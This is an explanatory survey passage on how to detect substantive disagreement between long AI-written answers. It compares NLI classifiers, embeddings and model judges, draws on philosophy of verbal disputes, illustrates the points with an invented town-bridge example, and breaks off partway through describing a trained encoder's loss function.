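# Detecting meaningful disagreement between long-form model outputs

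## The problem of comparing two long answers

Large language models can answer a single question with pages of text, such as a research report, a plan, a mathematical proof or a long chain of reasoning. Each of these long-form outputs contains many claims. Two models given the same question will almost never produce the same text, and one model given the question twice will usually produce two different texts. Many of the differences are only in wording. Others are substantive, meaning that the two texts cannot both be right, or that a reader would act differently depending on which one they read. Disagreement detection is the task of finding the substantive differences, ideally without a person having to compare the texts line by line.

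Some commercial software already tries to compare two long answers. In March 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Council to Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes research reports. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question. A separate judge model then summarises where the reports agree, where they diverge and which points appear in only one of them. Users still have both full reports next to the summary, according to Microsoft's support page.

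### Disagreement as a sign of error

Comparing two long answers is most useful when nobody has an answer key. A town council that asks whether to replace a bridge, for example, has no correct answer to check the reply against. One substitute is the model's own confidence, which a program can estimate from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, explain that this falls short because a model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. In their example, one model states with high confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 (it was 1941). A second model, which processes that answer without having to write its own, gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as one to check.

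Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree on any question in a test cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, they may both be right throughout or share all their mistakes. Disagreement is therefore evidence that someone has made an error, though it doesn't show who. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks, particularly if both learned from much the same text. The argument covers only tests with a fixed list of possible answers, where it is easy to see whether two answers differ. This is hard to determine for long texts.

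Experts do not have enough time to check everything. GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from professional work in 44 occupations, relies on practitioners to compare finished pieces of work because programs have trouble grading them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that one comparison took over an hour on average. Each model was compared nine times on each of 220 tasks, which at that rate comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. For research results, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) estimates that a careful review takes several hours of an expert's time and costs several times as much as producing the result.

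Reviewers are also getting harder to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites industry figures for a major journal submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled over eight years while the share accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Achim notes that acceptance rates alone do not show how much reviewing capacity exists, because the pool of reviewers may have grown. Still, anyone who needs a qualified reader now has to ask more people.

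A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But El Louadi (2026) argues in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement means what the original question meant, and whether the result matters. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, the machine-checked proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that a person had to audit took up only 55.6 kilobytes. Auditing them still required an expert, because they contained 218 custom definitions where established ones would have been easier to trust.

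### Why matching final answers is not enough

Comparing two models' answers is trivial when the question is multiple choice or the answer is a single number. Self-consistency, a popular technique, relies on such easy comparison. It collects many answers to one problem from the same model, discards the reasoning, and keeps the most common final answer.

The method needs answers that a program can extract and put into a standard form, as *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) points out. Even brief free-form answers cause trouble. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the researchers had to improvise by counting stretches of text that recurred across the answers as votes. More generally, *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) explains that two summaries,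 or two pieces of code, can be equivalent and yet differ in nearly every word and in how they are organised, so exact matching fails to detect that they agree.

A report also has no single final answer. Comparing only the recommendations can miss important differences, because two reports can recommend the same thing on incompatible grounds, and the reader may care more about a cost estimate on page four. A plan often ends at the goal the question already named, so the differences of interest are in the steps. Proofs are the extreme case, because the question states the theorem and every attempted proof, sound or not, ends with it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object to scoring only final answers because models sometimes reach a right answer through a spurious inference, and mathematicians reject a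 result with a faulty derivation even when the final number is correct.

### The Mill Street bridge

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A town council has set aside $7 million and asks two models whether the town should replace its Mill Street bridge, and if so how. Each model writes a report. Stripped of background and courtesies, the reports contain these claims:

| | Report A | Report B | Relation |
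|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rust has eaten away about a third of the steel in the main girders. | The main girders have lost roughly one third of their steel to corrosion. | Paraphrase |
| 2 | The bridge opened in the 1930s. | The bridge opened in 1934. | Difference of detail |
| 3 | A new bridge on the same site, including demolition of the old one, would cost $6.2 million at 2026 prices. | A new bridge on the same site, including demolition of the old one, would cost $9.4 million at 2026 prices. | Conflicting number |
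| 4 | Under the heading "Cars and light vans": The bridge is safe to use. | Under the heading "Heavy lorries": The bridge is not safe to use. | Apparent conflict that disappears when the reader takes in the scope |
| 5 | Work on the bridge cannot start without a licence to disturb the bats under its deck. | (Nothing about bats or licences.) | Omission |
| 6 | The town should replace the bridge in 2027. | The town should repair the girders in 2027 and put off replacement for ten years. | Different recommendations |

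Claim A3 is the third claim in Report A, B3 is the matching claim in Report B, and so on; there is no B5. The table makes the comparison look easier than it is because it already puts matching claims side by side. In the reports themselves, the cost comes first in B and near the end of A, with several paragraphs about traffic and the history of the mill in between.

The cost estimates differ even though they cover the same bridge, site and year's prices, so at least one is wrong. The council's $7 million falls between them. The two sentences about safety seem to contradict each other, but under their separate headings both can be true, because a bridge with weak girders can carry cars and still be dangerous for lorries.

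### Terms for the comparison

A claim is a single statement, taken from an output, that can be true or false by itself. If "The bridge is safe to use" appears under a heading about cars and light vans, it becomes a claim only once that context is added, as in "The bridge is safe for cars and light vans to use."

One text entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. B2 entails A2, since a bridge that opened in 1934 opened in the 1930s. A2 does not entail B2, because a bridge that opened in 1937 would also fit A2. The paraphrases A1 and B1 more or less entail each other. A contradiction is a pair of statements about the same thing that cannot both be true, such as A3 and B3 (the next section gives more careful tests). A pair is neutral if the truth of one statement leaves open whether the other is true. The difference between contradiction and neutrality can depend on the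 position of one word. In an example from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), "She didn't promise to help him" contradicts "She promised to help him" but is neutral towards "She promised not to help him", which may or may not be true as well.

A natural language inference (NLI) model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. These labels became standard in large collections of example pairs, such as the one in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Crowd workers read a description of a photograph and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The descriptions averaged 14 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and the new captions eight. Each text was a single short sentence, and both sentences in a pair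 described the same photo. Reports are much longer, and two sentences from different reports may not describe the same thing, as the safety claims in row 4 show. People also don't always choose the same label for the same pair. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) found annotators who disagreed with one another even though each was fairly confident.

Embedding similarity works without labels. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows then measures how similar the texts are, with 1 for arrows that point the same way. This measure is quick to compute, but it has no separate value for contradiction. It is also symmetric, so A2 is exactly as similar to B2 as B2 is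 to A2, even though only one of them entails the other.

A model judge is a language model that receives two texts with instructions for comparing them. The instructions can ask for the NLI labels, as a prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) does. That prompt defines entailment as a hypothesis that is "most likely true given the premise", which is looser than the definition above. If the girders are badly rusted, the bridge most likely needs repair, but this does not strictly follow. Other prompts ask which of two answers is better, with a tie as the third option, as Corrada-Emmanuel describes. A preference does not imply a conflict, since a judge can prefer the clearer of two reports that agree on everything. NLI models, embedding similarity and model judges are all comparators, which are procedures that take two texts and measure or classify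 how far they agree.

The texts to compare can come from one model or from several. A language model picks each successive word partly at random, so asking it the same question repeatedly can produce different answers, called samples. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to get more variety, such as rewording the question or raising the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness. Variation among the samples indicates how stable the model's answer is. If the council asked the model behind Report A its question ten times and got $6.2 million each time, it would learn that the model's answer is stable, but little about what the bridge would cost.

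Comparing a model's answers with those of other models gives different information from comparing its own samples with one another. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses both comparisons to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a comparator scores similarity from 0 to 1, and a model's samples have an average similarity of 0.9 to one another but only 0.6 to other models' answers. The variation within the model is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the paper's measure of aleatoric uncertainty, or the unpredictability of this model's own replies. The gap between models is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, its measure of epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about whether this was the right model to ask. If a model confidently repeats one mistake, its samples barely vary, so only the gap can reveal the mistake, and only when the other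 models don't make the same one.

### False alarms and misses

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it reports a conflict between texts that do not conflict in substance. A program that cut the reports into sentences and dropped the headings would compare "The bridge is safe to use" with "The bridge is not safe to use". It would very likely report a contradiction, and the council would then pay an engineer unnecessarily to resolve it.

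A miss is a real conflict that the detector fails to flag. The two cost claims are identical except for the figure, so a detector based on embedding similarity could easily score them as near-duplicates and miss a difference of $3.2 million. The council would then pay nobody to check the figures and might commit to a bridge it cannot afford.

It is easy to avoid either error by accepting more of the other. A detector that flagged every pair of claims worded differently would catch the cost conflict, but it would also send the engineer the paraphrase about rust, the opening date and the safety claims. That is not much better than asking the engineer to read both reports.

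## Contradiction, omission and merely verbal difference

The cost estimates in the bridge reports contradict each other because they cannot both be true, but they could both be false, since the true cost might be $8 million. Logicians call such claims contraries and reserve "contradictory" for pairs in which exactly one claim must be true, such as "The bridge opened in 1934" and "The bridge did not open in 1934". An NLI model's contradiction label covers both kinds, so when a model applies it to the two estimates, an engineer who shows that $6.2 million is too low has not shown that $9.4 million is right.

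Conflicts between real texts are often less strict than this. In *Identifying Conflicting Information in Texts*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning count two texts as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be considered true simultaneously", a definition from their *Finding Contradictions in Text* (2008). In one of their examples, a news text calls a man the amir of a militant group and another calls him a low-level militant. Only a reader who knows that an amir is a leader can see the conflict. Similarly, if Report B had described the girders as no weaker than on opening day, a reader would need to know that rust weakens girders to see a conflict with A1.

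The looser definition requires more judgement, but people seem to apply it fairly consistently. When the three researchers and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology separately labelled the same test pairs, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The same event

Two claims can conflict only if they concern the same event or object. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of a sentence about more than 2,000 deaths in the Johnstown Flood and another about 100 or more deaths in a ferry sinking. A program that compares the death tolls without checking whether they are from the same disaster can wrongly report a contradiction. Detecting entailment doesn't require this check, because a sentence about a different event doesn't support the hypothesis, so "not entailed" is the right answer.

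Their system, which predates large language models, scored how well the noun phrases in two sentences matched and discarded pairs with low scores. This improved precision (the share of reported contradictions that are real) by 6.8%. But the filter let through a pair of sentences, one about five Iraqi soldiers killed near Beiji on a Friday and one about three killed near Adhaim on a Saturday. Attacks on convoys were frequent at the time, so these were probably two separate attacks. Claims that Princess Diana died in Paris and that she died in London do conflict, because a person dies only once. Deciding whether two sentences describe the same event therefore takes some knowledge of how often such events happen. Two bridge reports would conflict if one gave 1934 as the opening year and the other gave 1951, but probably not if one mentioned a closure for repairs in 1987 and the other a closure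 in 2004.

Numbers can also differ without contradicting each other, because they may measure different things. De Marneffe and colleagues found that their system reported a conflict between a 32% rise and a 12% rise at Nike, although the first figure was for profit and the second for US orders. A3 and B3 avoid this problem only because both specify the site, the demolition and the price year. If B3 had used 2036 prices, inflation of a little over 4% a year would have explained the difference between $6.2 million and $9.4 million.

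### The same scope

A claim can concern the right object and still apply only under certain conditions, as the two safety claims do. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) handles this in LARA, a formal language in which AI agents can record research claims, supporting evidence and objections so that a program can work out which claims stand. In the paper's demonstration, "better" and "not better" conflict only if the two findings compare the same systems on the same metric in the same experimental setting.

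He and Liu tried the rule on two pairs of findings about pruning, which shrinks a neural network by removing parts of it. The findings in one pair compared the accuracy of the same two pruning methods in the same setting, so the program marked both as contested. The other pair compared a pruned network with an unpruned one. Pruning did better in a setting with the model BERT but not in one with a Llama model. The program recorded no conflict and let both findings stand, but left open whether they were comparable. Answering that takes what He and Liu call a bridging experiment, which tests both systems in one shared setting. They stress that the absence of a recorded conflict does not mean agreement.

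For A4 and B4, the object is the bridge, the metric is safety and the settings are "cars and light vans" and "heavy lorries". The settings differ, so there is no conflict yet. The council could get both models' judgements on the same vehicles by asking the first model whether the bridge is safe for heavy lorries, which costs far less than an engineer's visit. If the answer is yes, the two models disagree.

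The method depends on accurate labels, which He and Liu wrote by hand. It also treats settings as either identical or different, which is too crude for many reports. "Safe for all vehicles" and "not safe for heavy lorries" have different settings but contradict each other, because heavy lorries are vehicles. A better rule is that two claims contradict each other if one asserts a property of everything in one group, the other denies it of everything in another group, and the groups share a member.

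### Overlap, conflict and omission

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) sorts the clauses of two texts on one topic into three categories. Two clauses about the same event, fact or aspect overlap if they are compatible, even if one is more specific, and conflict if they are incompatible. Differences in wording, emphasis, tone or level of detail alone do not make a conflict. A clause is unique if nothing in the other text corresponds to it, so the other text omits it.

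Under this scheme, rows 1 and 2 of the bridge table are overlaps, row 3 is a conflict and A5 is unique. Row 6 is harder to classify, because a recommendation is not true or false in the way a stated cost is.

A difference in emphasis does not need its own category, and it becomes a conflict only when the emphasis is stated as a claim. The two bridge reports give the cost in different places, but neither contains a statement about how much cost should count. If one had contained "Cost should decide the matter" and the other "Safety should decide the matter, whatever the cost", those sentences would conflict.

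Omissions are by far the most common difference. Hossain and Karmaker collected about 22,000 pairs of news articles, political texts and peer reviews, and used language models to label them. An average pair had about eight overlaps, two conflicts and 39 clauses that appeared in only one of the texts. Conflicts are probably even rarer in ordinary pairs of texts, because the researchers dropped pairs in which the models had found none. A detector that treated every omission as a disagreement would report about 18 omissions for every conflict.

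Omitting a claim is different from denying it. Report B doesn't mention the bats, but the model's reasoning may have ruled out the need for a licence, or it may never have covered them. LARA similarly labels a claim a "gap" if it lacks a complete supporting argument and "defeated" if all its supporting arguments have met a successful objection. An omission does amount to a denial when the text is presented as complete. If Report B had contained the sentence "The town needs only a road closure permit", it would have contradicted A5 without mentioning bats. An omission can also matter a great deal without any contradiction. Report B recommends work on the girders in 2027, which also needs the licence if A5 is true.

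Annotators agreed least about conflicts. When three of them checked a sample of the labels, their agreement was 0.88 for conflicts and up to 0.95 for the other categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They accepted 83% of the conflicts that the models had found. One of the definition's examples shows why conflicts are hard to judge. Hossain and Karmaker count two texts as conflicting when one has officials saying that a policy would reduce household costs and the other has them acknowledging that it could increase costs for some households. Both statements can be true if costs fall for most households and rise for a few.

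The scheme also loses information that the bridge reports need. It extracts clauses word for word, so it drops any scope set by a heading. It has no category for two texts that make the same claim with different confidence, or for two that differ only in the sense in which they use a word.

### Confidence and hedges

Suppose Report A gives repaired girders a 70% chance of lasting ten years and Report B gives them 90%. The reports disagree, but they don't contradict each other about what will happen to the girders. Both estimates make survival more likely than not but allow for failure, and neither would be proved false if the girders lasted. Still, the chance of failure is three times as high in Report A, and a council might accept Report B's risk but not Report A's. If the percentages instead described how many repaired bridges of this type had lasted ten years, the reports would contradict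 each other, provided that both counted the same bridges.

Reports often express confidence with hedges, such as "likely", instead of numbers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of hedges and their probabilities, informed by a review of how people interpret such words. In the table, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 70% and "very likely" means 80% to 90%. The two reports might therefore use "likely" and "very likely" where the models' estimates were 70% and 90%.

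Hedges can cause an NLI model to report false contradictions. Eikema and colleagues trained language models to hedge an answer more heavily the more often their other samples contradicted it. This produced some odd sentences, such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Michell is still the model's answer here, and the hedge marks its low confidence. If another sample names Michell without a hedge, an NLI model can treat "almost impossible" as a denial and label the two samples contradictory, even though they give the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers instructed their model judge to delete the hedges before comparing two answers, without replacing them with negations.

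Deleting hedges can hide real disagreements. In a worked example from the judge's instructions, one answer states that LeBron James is likely a professional basketball player, and the other that he is very unlikely to be a basketball player. The instructions give the correct verdict as "no contradiction". This verdict makes sense for models that attach "unlikely" to their own best guess, but in an ordinary report the word warns that something probably won't happen or isn't true. Without their hedges, "The repaired girders will likely last ten years" and "The repaired girders are unlikely to last ten years" would become the same sentence, and the detector would miss a disagreement that is central to the case for repair.

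A detector can avoid both errors by comparing the assertion and the confidence separately. Eikema and colleagues extract both with a prompt that returns each assertion and a score from 0 to 1 for how firmly the answer commits to it. The two sentences about the girders would then have the same assertion and scores of roughly 0.6 and 0.25. In checks on 100 items each, the scores from OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rank correlation of 0.92 with human labels, and its contradiction verdicts were right 92% of the time. But the answers were single sentences responding to trivia questions, whereas a hedge in a long report may cover a whole paragraph.

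Short questions also create conflicts that would not exist in a report. In one example from the same instructions, the question is what happens to the veins in varicose veins, and the answers "becomes enlarged" and "becomes irritated by something" are labeled contradictory. A vein can be both, so the answers conflict only if the question has a single right answer. "What is wrong with the bridge?" can have several right answers, so a report that mentions rust does not conflict with one that mentions cracks in the deck.

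### Merely verbal disputes

Sometimes two people agree on all the facts and differ only over a word. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel went can still disagree about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, then to its side, then behind it.

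Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. To test for this, he bars the expression and looks for a sentence without it that the parties still dispute. Suppose one engineer calls a bridge safe for heavy lorries and another calls it unsafe. Under the test, they must describe the bridge without using "safe" or any synonym. If one puts the risk of collapse at 1 in 10,000 a year and the other at 1 in 100, they disagree about the bridge. If they agree on 1 in 10,000 but only one of them would ban lorries, they disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is also a real dispute. If they agree on the risk, the ban and everything else that bears on the question, the dispute was verbal.

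The reasoning behind the last verdict has three steps:

1. If the engineers disagreed about more than the word "safe", they could state some part of their disagreement without it.
2. Without the word, they agree on every statement that bears on the original question.
3. Therefore they disagreed only about the word.

A statement bears on a dispute if settling the statement either way would lead reasonable people to settle the dispute too. Chalmers excludes statements that do this only by fixing how people use the disputed word. For example, the engineers might disagree about whether the national bridge code defines "safe", but their dispute would still not be about the bridge.

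Premise 1 fails when the language has no other words for the matter. If "good" were a language's only moral term, people who could not use it could not state their moral disagreements, even though those disagreements would still be real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and involve only very basic concepts. "Should" may express one of these concepts. Without "should" and its synonyms, part of the dispute in row 6 might become impossible to state, but the council would still have to choose between replacement and repair.

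Premise 2 is harder to establish because it requires a search that finds nothing. Engineers can answer further questions, but a finished report may not give the risk of collapse, in which case the right verdict is "unsettled". *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* makes a similar point about philosophy, where people choose their words with care and anyone who calls a debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof. A mistake here is serious because, as Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, calling a dispute verbal implies that it should end. A detector that wrongly labels a conflict as verbal misses a real disagreement, and probably nobody will look at it again.

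Chalmers also considers the objection that people can agree on everything else and still disagree about what something really is. The engineers agree that the bridge's risk of collapse is below 1 in 1,000 a year and that it cannot carry every load in the current code, but one of them insists that a bridge must carry all those loads to be really safe. Chalmers replies that nothing about the bridge depends on who is right. If the question is what people mean by "safe", a study of how they use the word can answer it.

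He allows that the choice of word sometimes matters, as in laws and contracts. If a state grant paid only for bridges that were "unsafe", the council would need to know what the grant meant by the word. A lawyer could find that out, and inspecting the girders again would not help. The reply is convincing for reports like these, because the council wants to know about the bridge. If "real safety" meant that the risk was acceptable, the engineers could say so without the word "safe", and the test would detect their disagreement.

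Whether a dispute is merely verbal depends on what else the parties believe, so a detector cannot rely on a list of ambiguous words. Ambiguity can also hide a disagreement. Two reports may both call a bridge safe while using different limits on acceptable risk, and a detector that checks only for conflicting sentences will miss the difference.

### Hard pairs

These pairs are variations on the bridge reports. In each case the wording alone suggests the wrong verdict or leaves the matter open.

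| One report | The other report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new bridge would cost more than $6 million. | A new bridge would cost $9.4 million. | Difference of detail | $9.4 million is more than $6 million. |
| A new bridge would cost $6.2 million at 2026 prices. | A new bridge would cost $9.4 million at 2036 prices. | Unsettled | Inflation could explain the gap. |
| The bridge is safe for all vehicles. | The bridge is not safe for heavy lorries. | Contradiction | The scopes differ, but both include heavy lorries. |
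| Work cannot start without a bat licence. | The town has every permit it needs. | Compatible | The town may already have the licence. |
| The repaired girders will likely last ten years. | The repaired girders may not last ten years. | Compatible | "Likely" leaves room for failure. |
| The repaired girders will likely last ten years. | The repaired girders are unlikely to last ten years. | Disagreement in confidence | The assertion is the same, but the odds point in opposite directions. |
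| The town should replace the bridge. | The town should keep the piers and install new girders and a new deck. | Possibly verbal | It depends on whether "replace" includes new piers. |
| The bridge is safe for heavy lorries. | The bridge is safe for heavy lorries. | Possible hidden disagreement | The reports may use different limits on risk. |

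## Judging whether two answers mean the same

Many detectors sort answers into groups that mean the same thing and count any difference between groups as disagreement, without looking for contradictions. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed the test of sameness that many later methods use, usually called bidirectional entailment. Under this test, two answers mean the same if each entails the other. "The bridge opened in 1934" and "1934 was the year in which the bridge opened" pass. Claims A2 and B2 in the bridge reports fail, because "1934" entails "the 1930s" but "the 1930s" does not entail "1934".

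### Sameness relative to a question

Short answers often make sense only with the question. The word "Paris" alone is not a claim, so it entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that the capital of France is Paris. Kuhn and colleagues therefore put the question in front of each answer before comparing the answers.

The question can also determine which parts of an answer matter. Suppose the council asks when the bridge opened, and one model's answer is "1934" while another's is "It opened in 1934 and carried trams until 1951". These answers fail the bidirectional entailment test because "1934" entails nothing about trams, but both give the same opening year, which is what the council asked for. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, call this kind of agreement factual equivalence and argue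 that comparators should measure it.

Factual equivalence suits narrow questions. It is a riskier standard for "Should the town replace its bridge, and if so how?", because comparing only the recommendations would leave out the bat licence. The right level of detail also depends on the reader. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which some of a model's answers dated the launch of a broadcaster's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program used in the paper put these into separate clusters and so treated the model as uncertain, although the exact day probably didn't matter.

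### Chains of near-paraphrases

Sorting answers into separate groups works only if sameness is an equivalence relation. Every answer must match itself, and if X matches Y, then Y must match X. The relation must also be transitive, meaning that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X must match Z. Strict entailment is transitive, so bidirectional entailment is too. Kuhn and colleagues rely on this to save work by comparing a new answer with only the earliest member of each existing cluster, since a match with one member should imply a match with all.

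In practice, a comparator's matches are not always transitive. If three answers recommend that the town "replace", "rebuild" and "overhaul" the bridge, a comparator might match "rebuild" with each of the other two but not match "replace" with "overhaul". If "replace" comes first, "rebuild" joins its cluster and "overhaul" starts a new one. If "rebuild" comes first, both of the others join it, and the program counts all three answers as agreeing. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that order might affect their clusters, though they noticed no real problem when they inspected the output, which was mostly short answers.

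Embeddings have the same weakness. Suppose a program matches two answers if the cosine of the angle between their vectors is above 0.5, which means an angle below 60 degrees. If three vectors lie at 0, 50 and 100 degrees, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.64 and matches, but the first and last have a cosine of −0.17 and do not match.

*VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025), two methods for models that answer questions about images, remove the effect of order by linking every pair of answers that match and treating all connected answers as one cluster. But this makes chains more harmful, because "replace" and "overhaul" now always end up together and a single wrong match can merge two large clusters. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) measures how varied models' knowledge is by clustering claims. It lets a claim join a cluster if it matches any one member, and needs a further step to break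 up the larger clusters. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) avoids comparing pairs by giving a model judge all the answers in one prompt and asking for a cluster number for each. These clusters cannot overlap, so the judge still has to assign "rebuild" to just one of them.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) gives some idea of how often transitivity fails, although its judges compared the quality of texts, not their meaning. A violation occurs when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Across four judges and four criteria, the average violation rate was only 0.8% to 4.1%, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one violation. Ten answers form 120 groups of three, so even a 1% rate would produce about one inconsistency per question.

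### Comparators that take both answers at once

Hoche and colleagues divide each existing method into a comparator (their word is "operator") and an aggregator. For N answers, the comparator produces an N-by-N table S with a score for each pair. The aggregator F reduces the table to a single number, U = F(S), which measures the model's uncertainty. Some aggregators form clusters and compute the entropy over them, as the next section explains, and others work directly on the scores. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have worked mostly on aggregators and have borrowed their comparators from other tasks. The comparator matters even more for a council with two reports, because the table then holds only one score of interest and no aggregator can make up for an error in it.

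An NLI cross-encoder takes both answers as a single input, each with the question in front of it, and returns a probability for each of the three NLI labels. The program then swaps the answers and runs the model again. Comparing every pair among 20 answers takes 380 runs, although each run takes little compute because NLI models are small. Kuhn and colleagues compared their model's classifications with hand labels for 300 samples from each of two question sets. The classifications were correct for 92.7% of samples in one set and 95.3% in the other. At a very high temperature, where many answers were nonsense, accuracy fell to 61%.

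NLI models typically fail on answers of unequal length. Hoche and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and paired the shortest correct answer with the longest correct one. In their example, the short answer is "Charles Darwin" and the long one is a sentence naming him as the author of *The Origin of Species* and giving the year of publication. The average entailment probability across 1,000 such pairs was 0.29.

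The additional detail in the long answer, which Hoche and colleagues blame, can explain only part of the low score. It blocks entailment from the short answer to the long one, but the score averages both directions, so a model that always rejected short-to-long and always accepted long-to-short would have scored 0.5. The NLI model must often have missed entailments that hold even under the strict definition. It scored slightly lower, at 0.27, on pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris". NLI training data consists mostly of complete sentences and contains few fragments.

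Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as a judge, giving it the question and both answers and asking whether one answer entails the other. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. Comparing answers in pairs this way takes two calls to a large language model per pair, so it usually costs much more than using an NLI model.

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, reduce the judging needed for long answers. Their program lines up several samples from one model and finds the stretches of text that all of them share. The judge then compares only the passages in between. In biographies, five samples shared about seven stretches averaging 7.7 words each, and the method used a judge over 80% less than other methods did. Two different models would probably share less wording, so the judge would have more to compare.

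A judge's verdicts also depend heavily on its instructions. *VISTA* instructs the judge to ignore differences in the level of detail and check whether one answer's core claim covers the other's, so "1934" and "the 1930s" could well count as the same. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* instructs the judge to ignore hedges, which can hide the disagreements about confidence described in the previous section. Two detectors can therefore report different amounts of disagreement about the same texts only because their prompts define sameness differently. Some judges' verdicts also change with the order of the two texts, a problem discussed in the section on testing detectors.

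### Comparators that turn each answer into a vector

A general sentence encoder runs once per answer, and comparing the resulting embeddings takes almost no time. Comparing 20 answers therefore takes 20 encoder runs, while an NLI model needs 380 runs to check every pair in both directions. For two whole reports, both methods need two runs. But if a program splits each report into 40 claims, checking every cross-report pair in both directions takes 3,200 runs of an NLI model, compared with 80 of an encoder.

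Encoders often fail to distinguish answers that share their topic and wording but differ in the one fact that matters. To measure this, Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model replace the key fact with a false one while keeping the style and structure. In one pair, the only difference is whether Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. The average cosine similarity was 0.91, even though the paired answers contradicted each other.

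In *CheckEmbed*, Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024) report better results with larger encoders, most of which had about seven billion parameters. They compared passages that looked similar but had very different meanings with passages that looked different but meant much the same. The similarity scores of the two groups hardly overlapped. Their method also represents a whole long answer with a single embedding. On 238 biographies with hand-labelled errors, its scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with accuracy, compared with 0.74 for an NLI-based method.

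These results are consistent with the 0.91, because texts with very different meanings are easier to tell apart than texts that differ in a single fact. If two 40-claim reports differed only in the cost of the bridge, their embeddings would probably be very close.

A program can also take vectors from the language model itself. As a model processes an answer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each word, and the state at the last word can serve as an embedding of the whole answer. This is the fastest comparator, taking about 0.01 seconds for 20 answers in tests by Hoche and colleagues, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies with closed models rarely give. It typically fails by giving too much weight to the end of the text. Hoche and colleagues found 491 questions for which a right and a wrong answer ended in the same four words, such as "Heath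 Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The average cosine similarity between their hidden states was 0.87.

On very short answers, the choice of comparison method may make little difference. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, had a person sort 100 answers to each of 131 questions by meaning. They counted how often each method agreed with the person about whether two answers meant the same. On questions whose answers did not all mean the same, an NLI model agreed on 85% of pairs, a model judge on 84% and an embedding method on 82%. But the embedding method needed a strict threshold, with a cosine similarity of at least about 0.93 between neighbouring answers. With a threshold of 0.85, its agreement fell to 66%.

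### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues built an encoder that takes the question and one answer together. This also works without special training. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) put the question in front of each answer and passed the combined text to an existing encoder, because an answer such as "London" is ambiguous without the question. On short answers, their results were competitive with NLI-based clustering, but they tuned the clustering settings separately for each model and question set, using answers already marked right or wrong.

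The training method of Hoche and colleagues needs no labels for sameness. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had a larger model mark each answer right or wrong against a reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example is a triplet from one question: a right answer called the anchor, another right answer and a wrong answer. The encoder's penalty, or loss, on a triplet is

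loss = max(0, s(anchor, wrong) − s(anchor, right) + 0.2),

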